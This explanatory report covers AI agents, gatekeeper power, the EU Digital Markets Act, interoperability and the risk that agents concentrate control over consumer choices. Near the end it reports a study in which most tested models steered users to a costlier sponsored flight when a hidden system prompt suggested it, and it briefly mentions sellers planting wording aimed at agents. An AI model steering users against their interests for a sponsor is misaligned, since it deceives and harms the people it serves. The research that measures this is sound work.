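# AI Agents, Gatekeeper Power and Mandated Interoperability

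## AI agents, gatekeepers and interoperability: the basic ideas

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks for a user by operating other software. Agents now search, buy, book and send messages. Most people reach one through an AI assistant, a product that connects users to an AI model, such as Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT or Apple's Siri AI. Competition authorities are interested in agents because a gatekeeper, a firm that controls an important route between businesses and their customers, can influence which businesses get the customers and what they pay for them. Regulators have spent years on the gatekeepers of search, app stores and phone operating systems. Agents open a new route to customers, but for now most of them run on devices and software that the existing gatekeepers control.

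### What happens when an agent orders groceries

Suppose someone holds down the home button on a phone and asks an assistant to order the week's groceries for an evening when the household is home. The phone's operating system passes the request to the assistant, often with whatever is on the screen. The assistant sends it to a large language model, which breaks the job into steps: find a free evening in the calendar, look up the last order, pick a shop, fill a basket, choose a delivery slot and pay. A program then runs the model in a loop. The model proposes an action, the program carries it out, for example with a tap or keystroke, and then sends back the result, such as a new screenshot, so the model can propose the next action. The loop stops when the order has gone through or the agent needs the user's approval.

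An agent can operate an app as a person would, by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Bostoen and Krämer (2025), in *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*, report that the first agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic worked this way, without special help from the app's owner. The alternative is an application programming interface (API), a channel that a software owner provides for other programs. With an API, the agent doesn't have to guess what is on a screen, but the API exists only if the owner offers it.

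Besides the user, four kinds of firm take part in the grocery order. The agent provider supplies the agent, perhaps on top of a model that it rents from someone else. The provider of the operating system or browser controls the microphone, the screen and the calendar, and also less visible things such as power management, which, as Bostoen and Krämer (2024), in *AI Agents and Ecosystems Contestability*, point out, an agent may need in order to keep working in the background. The shopping itself happens on a platform or in an app, for instance a delivery marketplace. The seller owns the groceries. Each firm has its own means of interfering with the order:

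| Party | How it can block | How it can rank | How it can charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent provider | Leave a shop out of the options the agent considers | Put one shop or product ahead of others, or pick it outright | Subscriptions from users, commission from sellers |
| Operating system or browser | Withhold features such as the wake word or control of other apps | Make one assistant the default | App-store commission, payments for default placement |
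| Platform or app | Refuse automated visitors | Order its own search results | Commission on sales, advertising |
| Seller | Refuse to supply the marketplace | Little, outside its own shop | The price of the goods |

One company can hold several of these positions. Google makes Android, the Chrome browser, an app store, a shopping service and Gemini. It has largely kept for itself the Android features that let an assistant act inside other apps, for example to order food, according to the European Commission's announcement *Commission seeks feedback on measures to ensure interoperability with Google's Android* (2026).

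A single task can require several permissions. In an example from Bostoen and Krämer, a user sees a sweater on a billboard and wants the agent to buy it for delivery at a time when someone is home. The agent needs the phone's camera, a shopping app or browser, a payment service and the calendar, and any of the firms behind them can block the purchase. Some have a reason to do so even if they make no agent themselves. A delivery app, for example, loses much of its influence over customers who ask an agent for a pizza without knowing or caring which app supplied it. Commentators call this the "DoorDash problem", after the American delivery company.

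### Where gatekeeper power comes from

A delivery marketplace is what economists call a two-sided market because it serves two groups, shoppers and shops, and each joins to reach the other. The platform can therefore earn its money mainly from one side, which is why shops pay commission and shoppers often pay little. The marketplace also has a network effect, meaning that it becomes more valuable to its users as more people join. More shoppers attract more shops, which attract more shoppers. If this effect is strong enough, the market can tip, and nearly everyone ends up on one platform even if a rival's product is just as good.

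How much power this gives the platform depends on whether users single-home, using one provider for a purpose, or multi-home, using several side by side. Suppose a shop has 100 potential customers, makes a profit of €1 on each, and reaches them through two makes of phone. About 60% of users in the EU have an Android device, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), so suppose 60 of the customers carry one make and 40 the other. If nobody carries both, a shop that rejects the larger phone maker's terms loses €60, however good its presence on the other phone. The phone maker can therefore demand almost €60 before the shop does better by leaving. If all 100 customers carried both phones, the shop could leave one and lose nothing, so the phone maker could demand almost nothing. Economists call the single-homing case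 a competitive bottleneck. A phone maker can have this power without a majority share, since the smaller one can demand almost €40.

In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, the economist Fiona Scott Morton (2026) applies this reasoning to AI. People generally carry one phone, so a firm whose assistant gets poor access to that phone cannot properly serve its owner. Multi-homing among assistants is easier, because a user can install several on the same phone, but defaults and memory discourage it. A default is the option a user gets without choosing. Scott Morton notes that Google paid phone makers, carriers, browser companies and Apple tens of billions of dollars a year to be the default search engine. Those payments would be hard to explain if users readily changed their settings. Memory matters because an agent that has learned a household's tastes over several years is hard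 to leave unless the user can take that history to another agent.

Whether the market for agents will tip is less certain. Some economists argue that a large user base is less of an advantage in AI than it was in search, because developers train models beforehand and the models learn little from their users. Bostoen and Krämer doubt that this holds for agents, which remember their users and which developers increasingly improve by reinforcement learning. That method rewards good outcomes and so benefits from user feedback. Scott Morton grants that competition among AI services is arguably livelier today than it was in search when Google signed its first exclusive contracts. She still fears tipping, because AI develops so fast that a rival shut out briefly may not recover.

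### Dominance, monopoly power and gatekeeper status

Competition law has older concepts of market power. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) forbids firms to abuse a dominant position. In its 1978 *United Brands* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice described dominance as economic strength that allows a firm to behave largely independently of its competitors and customers. An authority has to define a market, show that the firm dominates it (a lasting share above 50% is normally enough) and then prove an abuse, because dominance itself is lawful. The American equivalent, Section 2 of the Sherman Act, is harder to satisfy. It defines monopoly power, through case law, as the power to control prices or exclude competition, and courts usually look for a share well above half. The plaintiff must also show that the firm won or kept its position by shutting out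 rivals and not simply by having the better product.

A firm can be a bottleneck without clearly meeting either test. Apple's share of phone users in the EU is at most about 40%, too low for a presumption of dominance over phones, yet every app maker that wants to reach iPhone owners has to deal with Apple. An authority can define a narrower market, such as mobile payments on iPhones, but it has to establish that definition in each case.

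Access claims are harder still. Bostoen and Krämer explain that when a firm has reserved a feature for its own use, a rival seeking access under Article 102 must show that the feature is indispensable. The Court of Justice relaxed this requirement in its 2025 *Android Auto* judgment, but only for platforms whose owners developed them with outside users in mind. The cases also take a long time. The Commission ruled against Google in July 2018 over the apps that phone makers had to pre-install on Android, and the Court of Justice confirmed the €4.125 billion fine almost eight years later, on 2 July 2026 (PPC Land, 2026).

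### How the Digital Markets Act works

The EU's answer to these delays was a regulation that sets duties in advance for the largest platforms. Under the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), or DMA, the Commission designates a firm as a gatekeeper for a particular core platform service. There are ten kinds: online intermediation services (marketplaces and app stores, for example), search engines, social networks, video-sharing platforms, messaging services, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing and online advertising. The Commission need not define a market or prove any harm. It presumes that a firm is a gatekeeper if the firm passes three numerical tests:

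- It had an EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and it offers the same service in at least three member states.
- The service had at least 45 million monthly active end users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population, and at least 10,000 yearly active business users.
- The user numbers reached those levels in each of the last three financial years.

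The presumption does not settle whether a service is designated, as cases in the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) show. Apple notified the Commission in November 2025 that Apple Ads and Apple Maps met the thresholds but argued that neither was an important gateway for businesses, and the Commission agreed in February 2026. Meta had Facebook Marketplace's designation lifted by removing business users until fewer than 10,000 remained. The Commission also opened investigations in November 2025 into Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, which are below the thresholds, because a firm can qualify on a qualitative assessment.

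The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) counts seven gatekeepers (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft) with a total of 23 services. None of the 23 is a virtual assistant. According to the European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*, AI features inside a designated service are already covered by the rules that apply to that service. How far the DMA applies to the companies that make agents is a separate legal question.

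A gatekeeper has six months after designation to comply with its duties, several of which matter for agents. It must not rank its own products above similar ones from rivals (self-preferencing). It must let users change default settings that steer them to its own products, and offer them a list of alternatives when they first use a search engine, browser or assistant of its that the Commission has designated. Under Article 6(7), it must give other firms free access to the same hardware and software features that its own services use. It must also let users take their data elsewhere.

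Duties this broad leave room for argument over what counts as compliance, so the Commission can issue a specification decision, a binding order that spells out the steps a particular gatekeeper must take. The procedure is quick by the standards of competition law. The Commission issues preliminary findings within three months, holds a public consultation, and makes a final decision within six months of opening the proceedings. A specification decision is not a finding of infringement and carries no fine. A gatekeeper that ignores one, or breaches the DMA's duties directly, risks a fine of up to 10% of worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for repeating an infringement within eight years, plus periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Actual fines have been far smaller. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million, about 0.1% of its yearly revenue, for making Facebook and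 Instagram users choose between consenting to the combination of their data for advertising and paying for a subscription.

### Vertical and horizontal interoperability

Interoperability is the ability of different systems to exchange information and use it. Vertical interoperability connects a platform with the services and devices that depend on it. Two specification decisions in 2025, for example, require Apple to let other makers' smartwatches show an iPhone's notifications, including pictures, and let wearers reply to them. The Commission's July 2026 order on Android imposes the same duty for rival AI assistants.

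Horizontal interoperability connects services that compete with each other. Article 7 of the DMA requires large messaging services to offer it, so that a person on a small messaging app can write to someone on WhatsApp. The duty covers texts and files between two people at first, group chats after two years, and voice and video calls after four. The gatekeeper must preserve the level of security, including end-to-end encryption, that it gives its own users. The European Commission reports that outside services can now connect to WhatsApp and Messenger, and that at least one small European company has entered the market as a result.

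Horizontal and vertical interoperability act on different sources of power. Horizontal interoperability between messaging services weakens the network effect, because a newcomer's customers can reach everyone on WhatsApp without joining it. Vertical interoperability, such as opening an operating system, limits how the owner can use its position in neighbouring markets, including the market for assistants, but doesn't affect how many people carry that phone. Agents mostly need vertical interoperability, since their difficulty is getting access to the calendar, the microphone and the apps.

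The European Union allows an exception to both duties. Gatekeepers may take integrity measures, which limit access to protect their systems, if the measures are strictly necessary and proportionate and the gatekeeper can justify them. The effect of this exception depends heavily on who decides what is strictly necessary.

### Foreclosure of agents and foreclosure by agents

Foreclosure is conduct that denies rivals the inputs or customers they need to compete. Bostoen, who teaches competition law at Tilburg, and Krämer, who teaches information systems at Passau, group the dangers by who does the foreclosing. Their report comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Meta and Qualcomm were among those that supported the project.

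Foreclosure *of* agents occurs when a platform keeps rival agents out, or admits them on worse terms than its own agent. The platform may withhold something a rival needs to function, such as the contents of the screen, or it may cut the rival off from users by pre-installing its own agent and making others hard to find.

Foreclosure *by* agents occurs when an agent provider has become the gatekeeper and uses that position to steer customers to options it profits from. Four conditions must hold. Few agents must remain, or users must feel unable to leave the one they have. Users must let the agent choose for them, or at least accept what it recommends. The provider must gain from a particular choice, for example because it owns a delivery service or takes money from one. And the sellers who lose out must have no other good way to reach those customers. Bostoen and Krämer add that the diversion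 may be invisible. A search engine that favours its own shopping service still shows a page of results, whereas an agent may show only the finished order.

They considered the exclusion of agents the more immediate risk and steering by agents the more distant one in July 2025, when agents were still mostly prototypes. There is also reason to be cautious about predicting that agents will become gatekeepers of consumption. Scholars once expected much the same of voice assistants, and Bostoen and Krämer concede that it did not happen.

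Reducing one of the two dangers can increase the other. An order that makes a phone platform admit outside agents weakens the platform's hold and gives users more agents to choose from, but it also gives the successful agents deeper access to people's phones, and so more influence over what those people buy and do. The first question is therefore whether mediation by agents concentrates control over behaviour, and in whose hands. The second is how ordering a platform to admit agents affects security and anyone's ability to supervise agents. An assistant that can read a calendar, watch the screen and press buttons in other apps is useful because of that access, but the same access makes it dangerous when it errs or when an attacker takes it over.

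## Does delegating choices to agents concentrate control over behaviour?

A firm that stands between buyers and sellers can have two kinds of power over them. Control over access is the power to decide who may reach the user. An app store uses it to reject an app, and a phone maker uses it to keep the wake word for its own assistant. Control over choice is the power to decide what the user buys, reads or does.

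A search engine has strong control over which shops people see but less control over what they choose. Someone searching for new running shoes gets a page of shops in an order the search engine decides. Many people look only at the top few, but they can scroll down, and they still have to pick a pair and pay for it. A chatbot asked the same question may name only two or three pairs. If the user tells an agent to buy "something like my old ones, under €100", the agent picks the pair and buys it. A shop ranked second on a search page still gets some customers, but a shop that is the agent's second choice gets none.

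The French competition authority (Autorité de la concurrence) makes a similar point in its opinion on the market for AI agents, *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026). Agents tend to satisfy a request with a single answer that draws on few sources and offers, so a provider that sets the conditions for appearing in that answer gains power over where demand goes.

How much power an agent gains depends on the instruction. If a user names both the product and the shop, the agent has almost nothing to decide, but if the user only says "get the groceries", it decides nearly everything. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the question of how agents should fill the gaps when people have not fully specified what they want. Those gaps will usually be wide, because much of an agent's appeal is that users don't have to spell everything out.

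### Why platforms resist agents

Existing platforms have reason to fear losing control over users' choices. *Superplatforms Are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) analyses the conflict between platforms and agents from the platforms' side. It uses "superplatforms" for services such as Google Search and Amazon that are the main entrance to other firms' products or information. Superplatforms earn money from attention by deciding what users see, selling the best positions, and using data from every click to sell them better. Google's advertising revenue was $264 billion in 2024.

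An agent upsets this business in stages. It searches and compares in the user's place, so the user no longer looks at the advertisements. It also collects the record of what the user wanted and accepted, which used to go to the platform. Once agents bring in enough customers, sellers have a reason to pay the agent's provider for exposure, or to offer their goods to agents without going through the platform. Economists call the removal of a middleman disintermediation, but re-intermediation is the better word here because the agent's provider replaces the platform as middleman.

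Lin and colleagues argue that platforms' obvious defences against agents are too weak. A platform can build its own agent, but Amazon's can only shop and Uber's can only book rides, while a traveller wants one agent that can check the flight, hotel and car together. A platform can also close its API or charge heavily for it, but this doesn't stop an agent that reads the screen and clicks as a person would. They therefore expect platforms to start interfering with agents on purpose, though they don't endorse this. Amazon has already sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent.

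Their evidence that agents have begun to displace platforms is thin. They point out that Google's share of global search fell below 90% for the first time since 2015, but Google still has most of the market. EMARKETER's *Google and ChatGPT's shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search* reports a 95% overlap between the users of ChatGPT and Google, unchanged since September 2025. People seem to be using assistants in addition to search. Platforms still have an incentive to resist before any displacement happens, because they would have little business left to protect once their customers had gone.

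### The concentration argument

If agents merely took over control of choice from platforms, it might end up no more concentrated than it was before. The argument that it will become more concentrated overlaps with the conditions for foreclosure by agents. It has five premises:

1. People hand a large share of their choices to agents.
2. Each person relies mostly on one agent, and most people rely on the same few.
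3. Users cannot easily see when an agent steers them.
4. The agent's provider gains from steering.
5. Switching to another agent costs too much for the threat of leaving to discipline the provider.

If all five hold, a few companies can persistently shift what very large numbers of people buy and do, for the companies' own benefit. Competition lawyers mostly worry about the sellers who lose out, but the argument also applies to users, and to their choice of news or clinic as much as to their shopping.

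### How much people delegate

ChatGPT has about 1.1 billion monthly users, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*, and 60% of AI users turn to it for shopping and purchasing. But most of them are asking for advice and still make the purchase themselves. When the Autorité de la concurrence published its opinion in July 2026, consumers in France could not yet buy through an agent. Agents sent French shopping sites less than 5% of their traffic, a share that the authority thinks could reach nearly 25% by 2030. Many of those visits would still end with a human choosing.

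Agents' skill at using websites is unlikely to be the main obstacle to delegation for long. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) cites results on WebArena, a test of agents carrying out tasks on realistic websites. The best score rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, compared with 78.24% for humans. The French authority points to other barriers: shops do not describe their products in a standard format, the industry has not settled on common protocols, and shoppers may not want to change their habits. Large-scale delegation is therefore still a forecast. For now, providers influence choice mainly through recommendations that users can ignore.

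### One main agent, or several

The market for AI assistants is concentrated by any measure, but the leader's share depends heavily on what one counts. According to figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, reported by PYMNTS, ChatGPT had 46.4% of global users at the end of May 2026, Google's Gemini 27.7% and Anthropic's Claude 10.3%, for a combined share of just over 84%. These shares appear to divide each assistant's users by the sum of all assistants' users, so someone who uses two assistants counts twice, and an assistant opened once a month counts as much as one opened every hour.

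Measures of activity put ChatGPT further ahead. It had 56.6% of web visits to the seven largest chatbots in October 2026, according to Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026). Graphite estimated ChatGPT's share of app and web sessions across six chatbots at more than 81% in September, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). The gap suggests that many people who have a second assistant seldom open it. None of these measures covers delegated choices, which nobody seems to have measured yet.

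The French authority finds that consumers and businesses commonly use several agents, partly because basic versions are free and some agents are specialised. PYMNTS also describes people who switch between agents depending on the task, and reports that 57% use Gemini for shopping. If that figure and the 60% for ChatGPT refer to the same group, at least 17% of AI users shop with both.

However, people who have two assistants do not necessarily rely on both. Apptopia (2026), a firm that tracks app use, compared the time people spent in their existing assistant in the 30 days before and after they downloaded another. In every case but one, they kept using the new app and spent more time in the old one. The exception was ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude, who spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT. People who add an assistant therefore mostly keep a favourite, but some move a good part of their activity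 to the new one.

### Bargaining power as a network effect

Users might also converge on one agent because of its bargaining power, regardless of the quality of its software, according to *Fueling Concentration* (Agranat and Gal, 2025). Shoppers who let an agent decide where to buy also let it threaten to take their business elsewhere. An agent with many such shoppers can ask a retailer for a better price and move their business if it refuses. The better price attracts more shoppers, which strengthens the threat and helps the agent get still better prices. The agent can also combine shoppers' bargaining power across products. People who buy flashlights and people who buy tomatoes have no reason to bargain together, but a retailer like Target sells both, so an agent acting for both groups can bargain with Target over all their purchases.

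Agranat and Gal borrow the network science term "preferential attachment" for the tendency of newcomers to join whatever already has the most connections. Networks that grow this way develop a few hubs with a very large number of links, and Agranat and Gal expect dominant agents to become such hubs.

Competition law would have trouble dealing with an agent's power over sellers. An agent that represents 25% of a retailer's buyers is well below the usual threshold for dominance, yet the retailer can hardly refuse to deal with it. An agent with 20% of flashlight buyers, 15% of tomato buyers and 10% of mug buyers would look weak in each market but still be strong against a shop that sells all three. Even proving market power would not be enough, because attracting customers with lower prices is not an abuse. Nor does it seem right to treat the users as a cartel, since each of them has only picked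 a service that works well.

This kind of power can be good for shoppers. In earlier work, Gal and Niva Elkin-Koren argued that agents that pool buyers' decisions can counter the power of dominant sellers. Agranat and Gal respond that buyers benefit only if the discounts reach them, and that a provider can keep the discounts if its users have no better alternative.

The Autorité de la concurrence sees no direct network effect among agents, because one person gains nothing immediately when another starts using ChatGPT. It does accept that there is an indirect effect, since a large user base attracts software developers, payment services and advertisers, who make the agent more useful. *The Agentic Economy* (2025) describes how this effect could become stronger. Businesses would supply their own agents to deal with customers' agents. If businesses offered these agents only inside a few firms'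 marketplaces, as they do with apps today, a user who left a marketplace would lose access to its sellers.

Part of the disagreement is about timing. The French authority describes assistants that answer questions, whereas Agranat and Gal describe agents that negotiate, and agents have nothing to negotiate over in a shop that charges everybody the same fixed price. Agranat and Gal's loop is a theoretical argument without data, and the largest assistant has recently lost market share, which is the opposite of what the loop would produce. That is weak evidence against it as long as agents do little bargaining. If they start to bargain more, the freedom that lets them bargain will also let them steer customers. An agent can threaten Target only if it can take the customer to another shop, and it can also use that freedom to benefit its provider.

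### Steering that users cannot see

In economics, a "principal" is someone who gets another party, the "agent", to act for them. The classic problem is that the principal can't fully observe what the agent does. Stocker and Lehr (2025) argue in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* that this problem is worse with AI agents because they may have "shadow principals": developers, platforms or advertisers whose aims also shape the agent's behaviour. A user who believes the agent serves only them has no reason to guard against this influence.

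Asking a second agent to check the first would help buyers detect steering, as would a record of the options the agent considered and its reasons for choosing one, which Marro and Torr want agents to keep. A buyer sees one finished order and cannot know what else was on offer, but a regulator can send the same request thousands of times, vary one detail and look for a pattern, so it may detect steering that no single user could. The French authority ran a small experiment on how two agents choose their sources, and it recommends that the state's technical experts run more such experiments.

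Whether providers gain from steering users depends on who pays them. The leading assistants are free at the basic level and charge subscriptions for more. A provider that relies on subscriptions has good reason to please its users, but commissions and advertising give it a reason to please sellers. OpenAI already lets people buy from Etsy, Shopify merchants and Walmart inside ChatGPT, according to *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) that argues against early regulation. Stocker and Lehr expect some companies to redirect their advertising budgets from websites to AI developers.

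The risk of losing users, usually cited as the check on steering, deters a provider from promoting bad purchases only if users notice and can leave. Experiments suggest that AI recommendations influence what people buy. An agent can also shift demand when no one has paid it to. *An Economy of AI Agents* raises the possibility of systematic distortions in agents' choices, and a model that tended to pick the first product in a list would be an example. If millions of people used it, the sellers at the top would gain sales without paying for them.

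### How easily users can leave

Marro and Torr make the most optimistic case. They argue that platforms are closed today partly because connecting two services has been expensive and partly because staying closed keeps customers in, and that agents weaken both reasons. An agent can read the technical descriptions of two services and write the code that translates between them, which used to take engineers weeks. Where a service offers no API, the agent can use its website, so a platform gains little by refusing to open up. People could keep accounts with several services, move their contacts and records between them, and let an agent compare every seller.

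When searching is easier, sellers face sharper competition. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) extends the point to new marketplaces, which usually fail because they start out empty. Agents can fill them at almost no cost, so network effects protect an incumbent only where the side of the market a newcomer lacks is both hard to simulate and hard to move. A new delivery service could fill its site with listings in a day, but it would still need couriers, whom software can't simulate. That would protect the incumbent only if its couriers were also hard to hire away.

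Most of this concerns lock-in to shops and platforms, while the concentration argument concerns lock-in to the agent. Marro and Torr concede that lock-in may return there, and that an agent provider with enough users gains leverage over other services and may favour those with which it has commercial deals. Their reasoning applies in part to the agent too. If a new agent can use any website a person can, it can also log in to the old agent and copy out the conversations, but it can't copy what the old agent has inferred about the user and never displayed. The Autorité de la concurrence notes that some providers offer tools for moving data, but that people who switch still have to learn a new product and may lose their history. Businesses also have to retrain staff and reconnect the agent to their other software.

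Users do leave AI assistants. EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share* reports churn rates (the proportion of users who stop using an app) of 25% for ChatGPT and 36% for both Claude and Grok, xAI's assistant. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) shows ChatGPT's share of visits to AI websites falling from about 76% in June 2025 to 53% in May 2026. Grok's share of app use rose from 1.6% to 15.2% in the year to January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), but Apptopia found that Grok's daily users in the US fell 28.2% between April and early summer.

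ICLE concludes from figures like these that leadership changes too quickly to predict lasting concentration. OpenAI and Anthropic grew large although the established platforms had more data and more customers. Meta put its assistant into WhatsApp, which has 3 billion users, and still had less than 1% of the chatbot market in January 2026. However, a count of website traffic would miss conversations inside WhatsApp.

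Most of the share that ChatGPT lost, however, went to Gemini, which rose from under 9% to around 27% of visits over the same twelve months. Google, which makes Gemini, also makes Android. The French authority considers entry fairly easy, because a newcomer can rent or download a model, but expansion hard, because the newcomer has to reach users who already have an assistant on their phone or in their office software. Running the model also costs more as people use it more, and tasks with many steps cost the most. Anthropic, the main counterexample, grew by getting Claude into other firms' products, including Slack and Microsoft 365, and onto the large cloud platforms. But if users who switch usually go to Google, competition between assistants could reduce OpenAI's lead while giving control over choice to a firm that already controls access on most phones. Scott Morton sees phones that respond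 to several assistants' wake words as a partial remedy, because people could then use the assistants side by side.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the effect of concentration. Consumers in a market make 100 million purchases a year and delegate half of them to agents. One provider handles 60% of the delegated purchases, or 30 million. If it shifts 10% of these towards sellers it favours, 3 million purchases move in one direction. If ten providers instead handle equal shares of the 50 million delegated purchases and each shifts 10%, each provider moves 500,000 purchases.

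Concentration does not increase the total. If four providers with 10% each share the rest of the first market, and shift purchases at the same rate, then 5 million purchases move in both markets. The difference is in how much the shifts cancel out. Suppose there are only two sellers and each provider favours one of them at random:

- With ten equal providers, the typical net shift (the root mean square) is 500,000 × √10, or about 1.6 million purchases. All ten favour the same seller only once in 512 cases.
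- With one large provider and four small ones, the typical net shift in millions is √(3² + 4 × 0.5²) = √10, or about 3.2 million. Even if all four small providers oppose the large one, a net 1 million purchases still go its way.

The result depends on how much people delegate. If they delegated 5% of purchases instead of half, the large provider would move 300,000 purchases. The example also assumes that the ten providers act independently, which is optimistic. If one rich seller pays all ten, or if all ten run on the same model and share its bias, the full 5 million purchases move together, as they would with a single provider.

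### Shared failures and the single point of supervision

The same arithmetic applies to accidents. In the invented market, people delegate about 137,000 purchases a day. If a faulty update spoils each provider's orders on one day a year, the total number of spoiled orders is the same however the market is divided. But a faulty update at the large provider spoils about 82,000 orders at once, while one at any of the ten equal providers spoils fewer than 14,000, and the other nine can take over some of the work. Many simultaneous failures can do more harm than the same number of scattered ones, for example by emptying a warehouse of a product that nobody wanted. A provider with most of the users is also the most rewarding target for attackers, although it can afford better security.

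Deliberate decisions spread in the same way. If a provider stopped its agents from buying medicines online, it would change the behaviour of millions of people overnight, without a law or a vote. The decision can also come from a government. In June 2026, American export restrictions cut off users outside the United States from Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, for some weeks. The Autorité de la concurrence uses the case to show how much agent makers depend on the firms whose models they rent, especially if they reach the model through an API. Competing agent makers that rely on the same model could all lose it on the same day.

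Users are poorly placed to catch such failures. People who go from doing a task to watching a machine do it become worse at stepping in when something goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983, and Marro and Torr apply it to agents. Stocker and Lehr add that the better an agent serves its user, the more the user trusts it, and the more exposed the user is if it goes wrong.

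That makes outside supervision more important, and concentration makes supervision easier. An authority can inspect three companies much more easily than three hundred, and a correction at one large provider reaches all of its users at once. The Digital Markets Act relies on this advantage, since the Commission has only seven gatekeepers to supervise. In a market of small providers, some running downloaded models on their own machines, it would have no such small group to supervise.

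But this advantage has limits. An authority can hardly suspend an agent that hundreds of millions of people need for their daily errands, so suspension, its strongest sanction, is also its least credible. The authority also relies on the provider for most of its information. And if an authority can correct everyone's agents from a single point, an owner, an intruder or a foreign government can redirect them from there too.

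Many agents could plausibly run on a few models, because renting a model is much easier than training one. Errors in those models would then spread almost as widely as in a market with a few agents, while supervisors who looked only at agents would have hundreds of firms to visit. Supervisors would do better to start with the model developers, although they would still have to check each agent's commissions and paid placement.

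## Self-preferencing and paid steering by AI agents

In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own comparison shopping service in its search results. Such services list different shops' prices for the same product. Google put its service's results in a box with pictures near the top of the page, while its ranking algorithms pushed rival services down. According to the Commission, even the best-placed rival appeared on average on page four, and the first page received about 95% of the clicks on ordinary results. This is the classic case of self-preferencing, which can also work through a default or an access point.

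The Court of Justice upheld the fine on appeal on 10 September 2024. It held that a dominant firm does not automatically break the law by treating its own products better, and that the circumstances decide whether it has stopped competing on the merits. The Court found that Google had, because its search engine supplied traffic that rivals could not replace and users rarely looked beyond the first few results. The Commission did not have to show that Google's search page was indispensable to rivals, the test that makes access claims so hard to win, because Google had already let them onto the page and then treated them worse there.

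The Commission opened its investigation in November 2010, almost fourteen years before the judgment. Article 6(5) of the DMA, which bans self-preferencing by gatekeepers, makes such a case much simpler because the Commission need not prove dominance or harm. The ban covers ranking and the crawling and indexing behind it. Gatekeepers must also rank on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory terms.

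### Ranking when there is only one answer

An agent may never produce a list, a problem that the DMA partly covers. It defines ranking as the relative prominence that a service gives to products, by whatever technical means, and expressly includes virtual assistants and cases where the user receives only one result. An assistant that answers a question about phones with a single model has therefore ranked that model first.

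An agent that buys the phone without asking is a harder case, because the definition of ranking refers to results that a service presents, organises or communicates, and the user sees nothing until the order is complete. The Commission could argue that the order confirmation communicates a single result. A gatekeeper could answer that it carried out an instruction and ranked nothing. Article 6(5)'s words on crawling and indexing may matter more, since an agent that never looks at rival shops can't choose them, however fairly it compares the shops it does look at. Whether Article 6(5) binds a particular agent maker depends on which of its services the Commission has designated.

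Self-preferencing is also harder to prove when an agent buys a single product, because there is no ranked list of results to inspect. A marketplace's agent might pick the marketplace's own batteries 60 times in 100 because they are the cheapest. To test for bias, an investigator would have to put a rival's name on the same offer, keep the price and rating the same, and see whether the agent picks it less often. Much of the research on agents' choices uses this method.

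### Four sources of bias

An AI agent can favour a product for reasons unrelated to the agent developer's own sales. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, distinguish self-preferencing from paid advertising and from manipulation by outsiders. The three can look the same to a user, but they call for different remedies. Experiments point to a fourth source, tendencies that a model acquires in training and that nobody chose.

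| Source of bias | Who causes it | How it reaches the choice | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preferencing | The provider of the agent or platform | It puts its own products first or leaves out rivals | Competition law and the DMA |
| Paid placement | Advertisers, with the provider's consent | The provider favours whoever pays | Disclosure, or limits on advertising |
| Training | Nobody in particular | The model repeats patterns in its training text | Testing and retraining |
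| Manipulation by sellers | Sellers, without the provider's consent | Product pages contain wording aimed at agents | Security and filtering |

Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is a product, u the user's preferences, c the situation and π the commercial intervention, such as an instruction to promote x. The first term is the chance that the agent picks x with the intervention, and the second is the chance without it. If an assistant names an airline in 20% of answers when the airline doesn't pay and 60% when it does, the influence is 40 percentage points.

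This definition works for payments and self-preferencing, but not for bias learned in training. Its baseline is the model's behaviour when nobody interferes, so a model that has always picked the most famous brand scores zero. Detecting that bias requires another benchmark, for example that the model should pick identical products equally often.

### Asking a model to favour a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how AI assistants respond when the firm running them asks them to promote a paying partner. They tried 23 models from seven families (Grok, GPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama) on an imaginary flight-booking site. The site used the system prompt, an operator's standing instructions that users normally don't see, to suggest but not require that the model prioritise certain airlines. The user then asked for a flight, and the model had to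 choose between a cheap one and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. The researchers drew the sponsors at random in each trial so that an airline's reputation could not explain the result, and ran 100 trials for every combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, Qwen-3 Next in 70%, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Averaged over all models, they recommended it 64.1% of the time to users whose requests suggested a privileged background and 48.6% of the time to users who seemed disadvantaged.

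To separate the user's interests from the company's, Wu and colleagues fitted an equation to the models' choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheap fare − sponsored fare) / user's wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored fare

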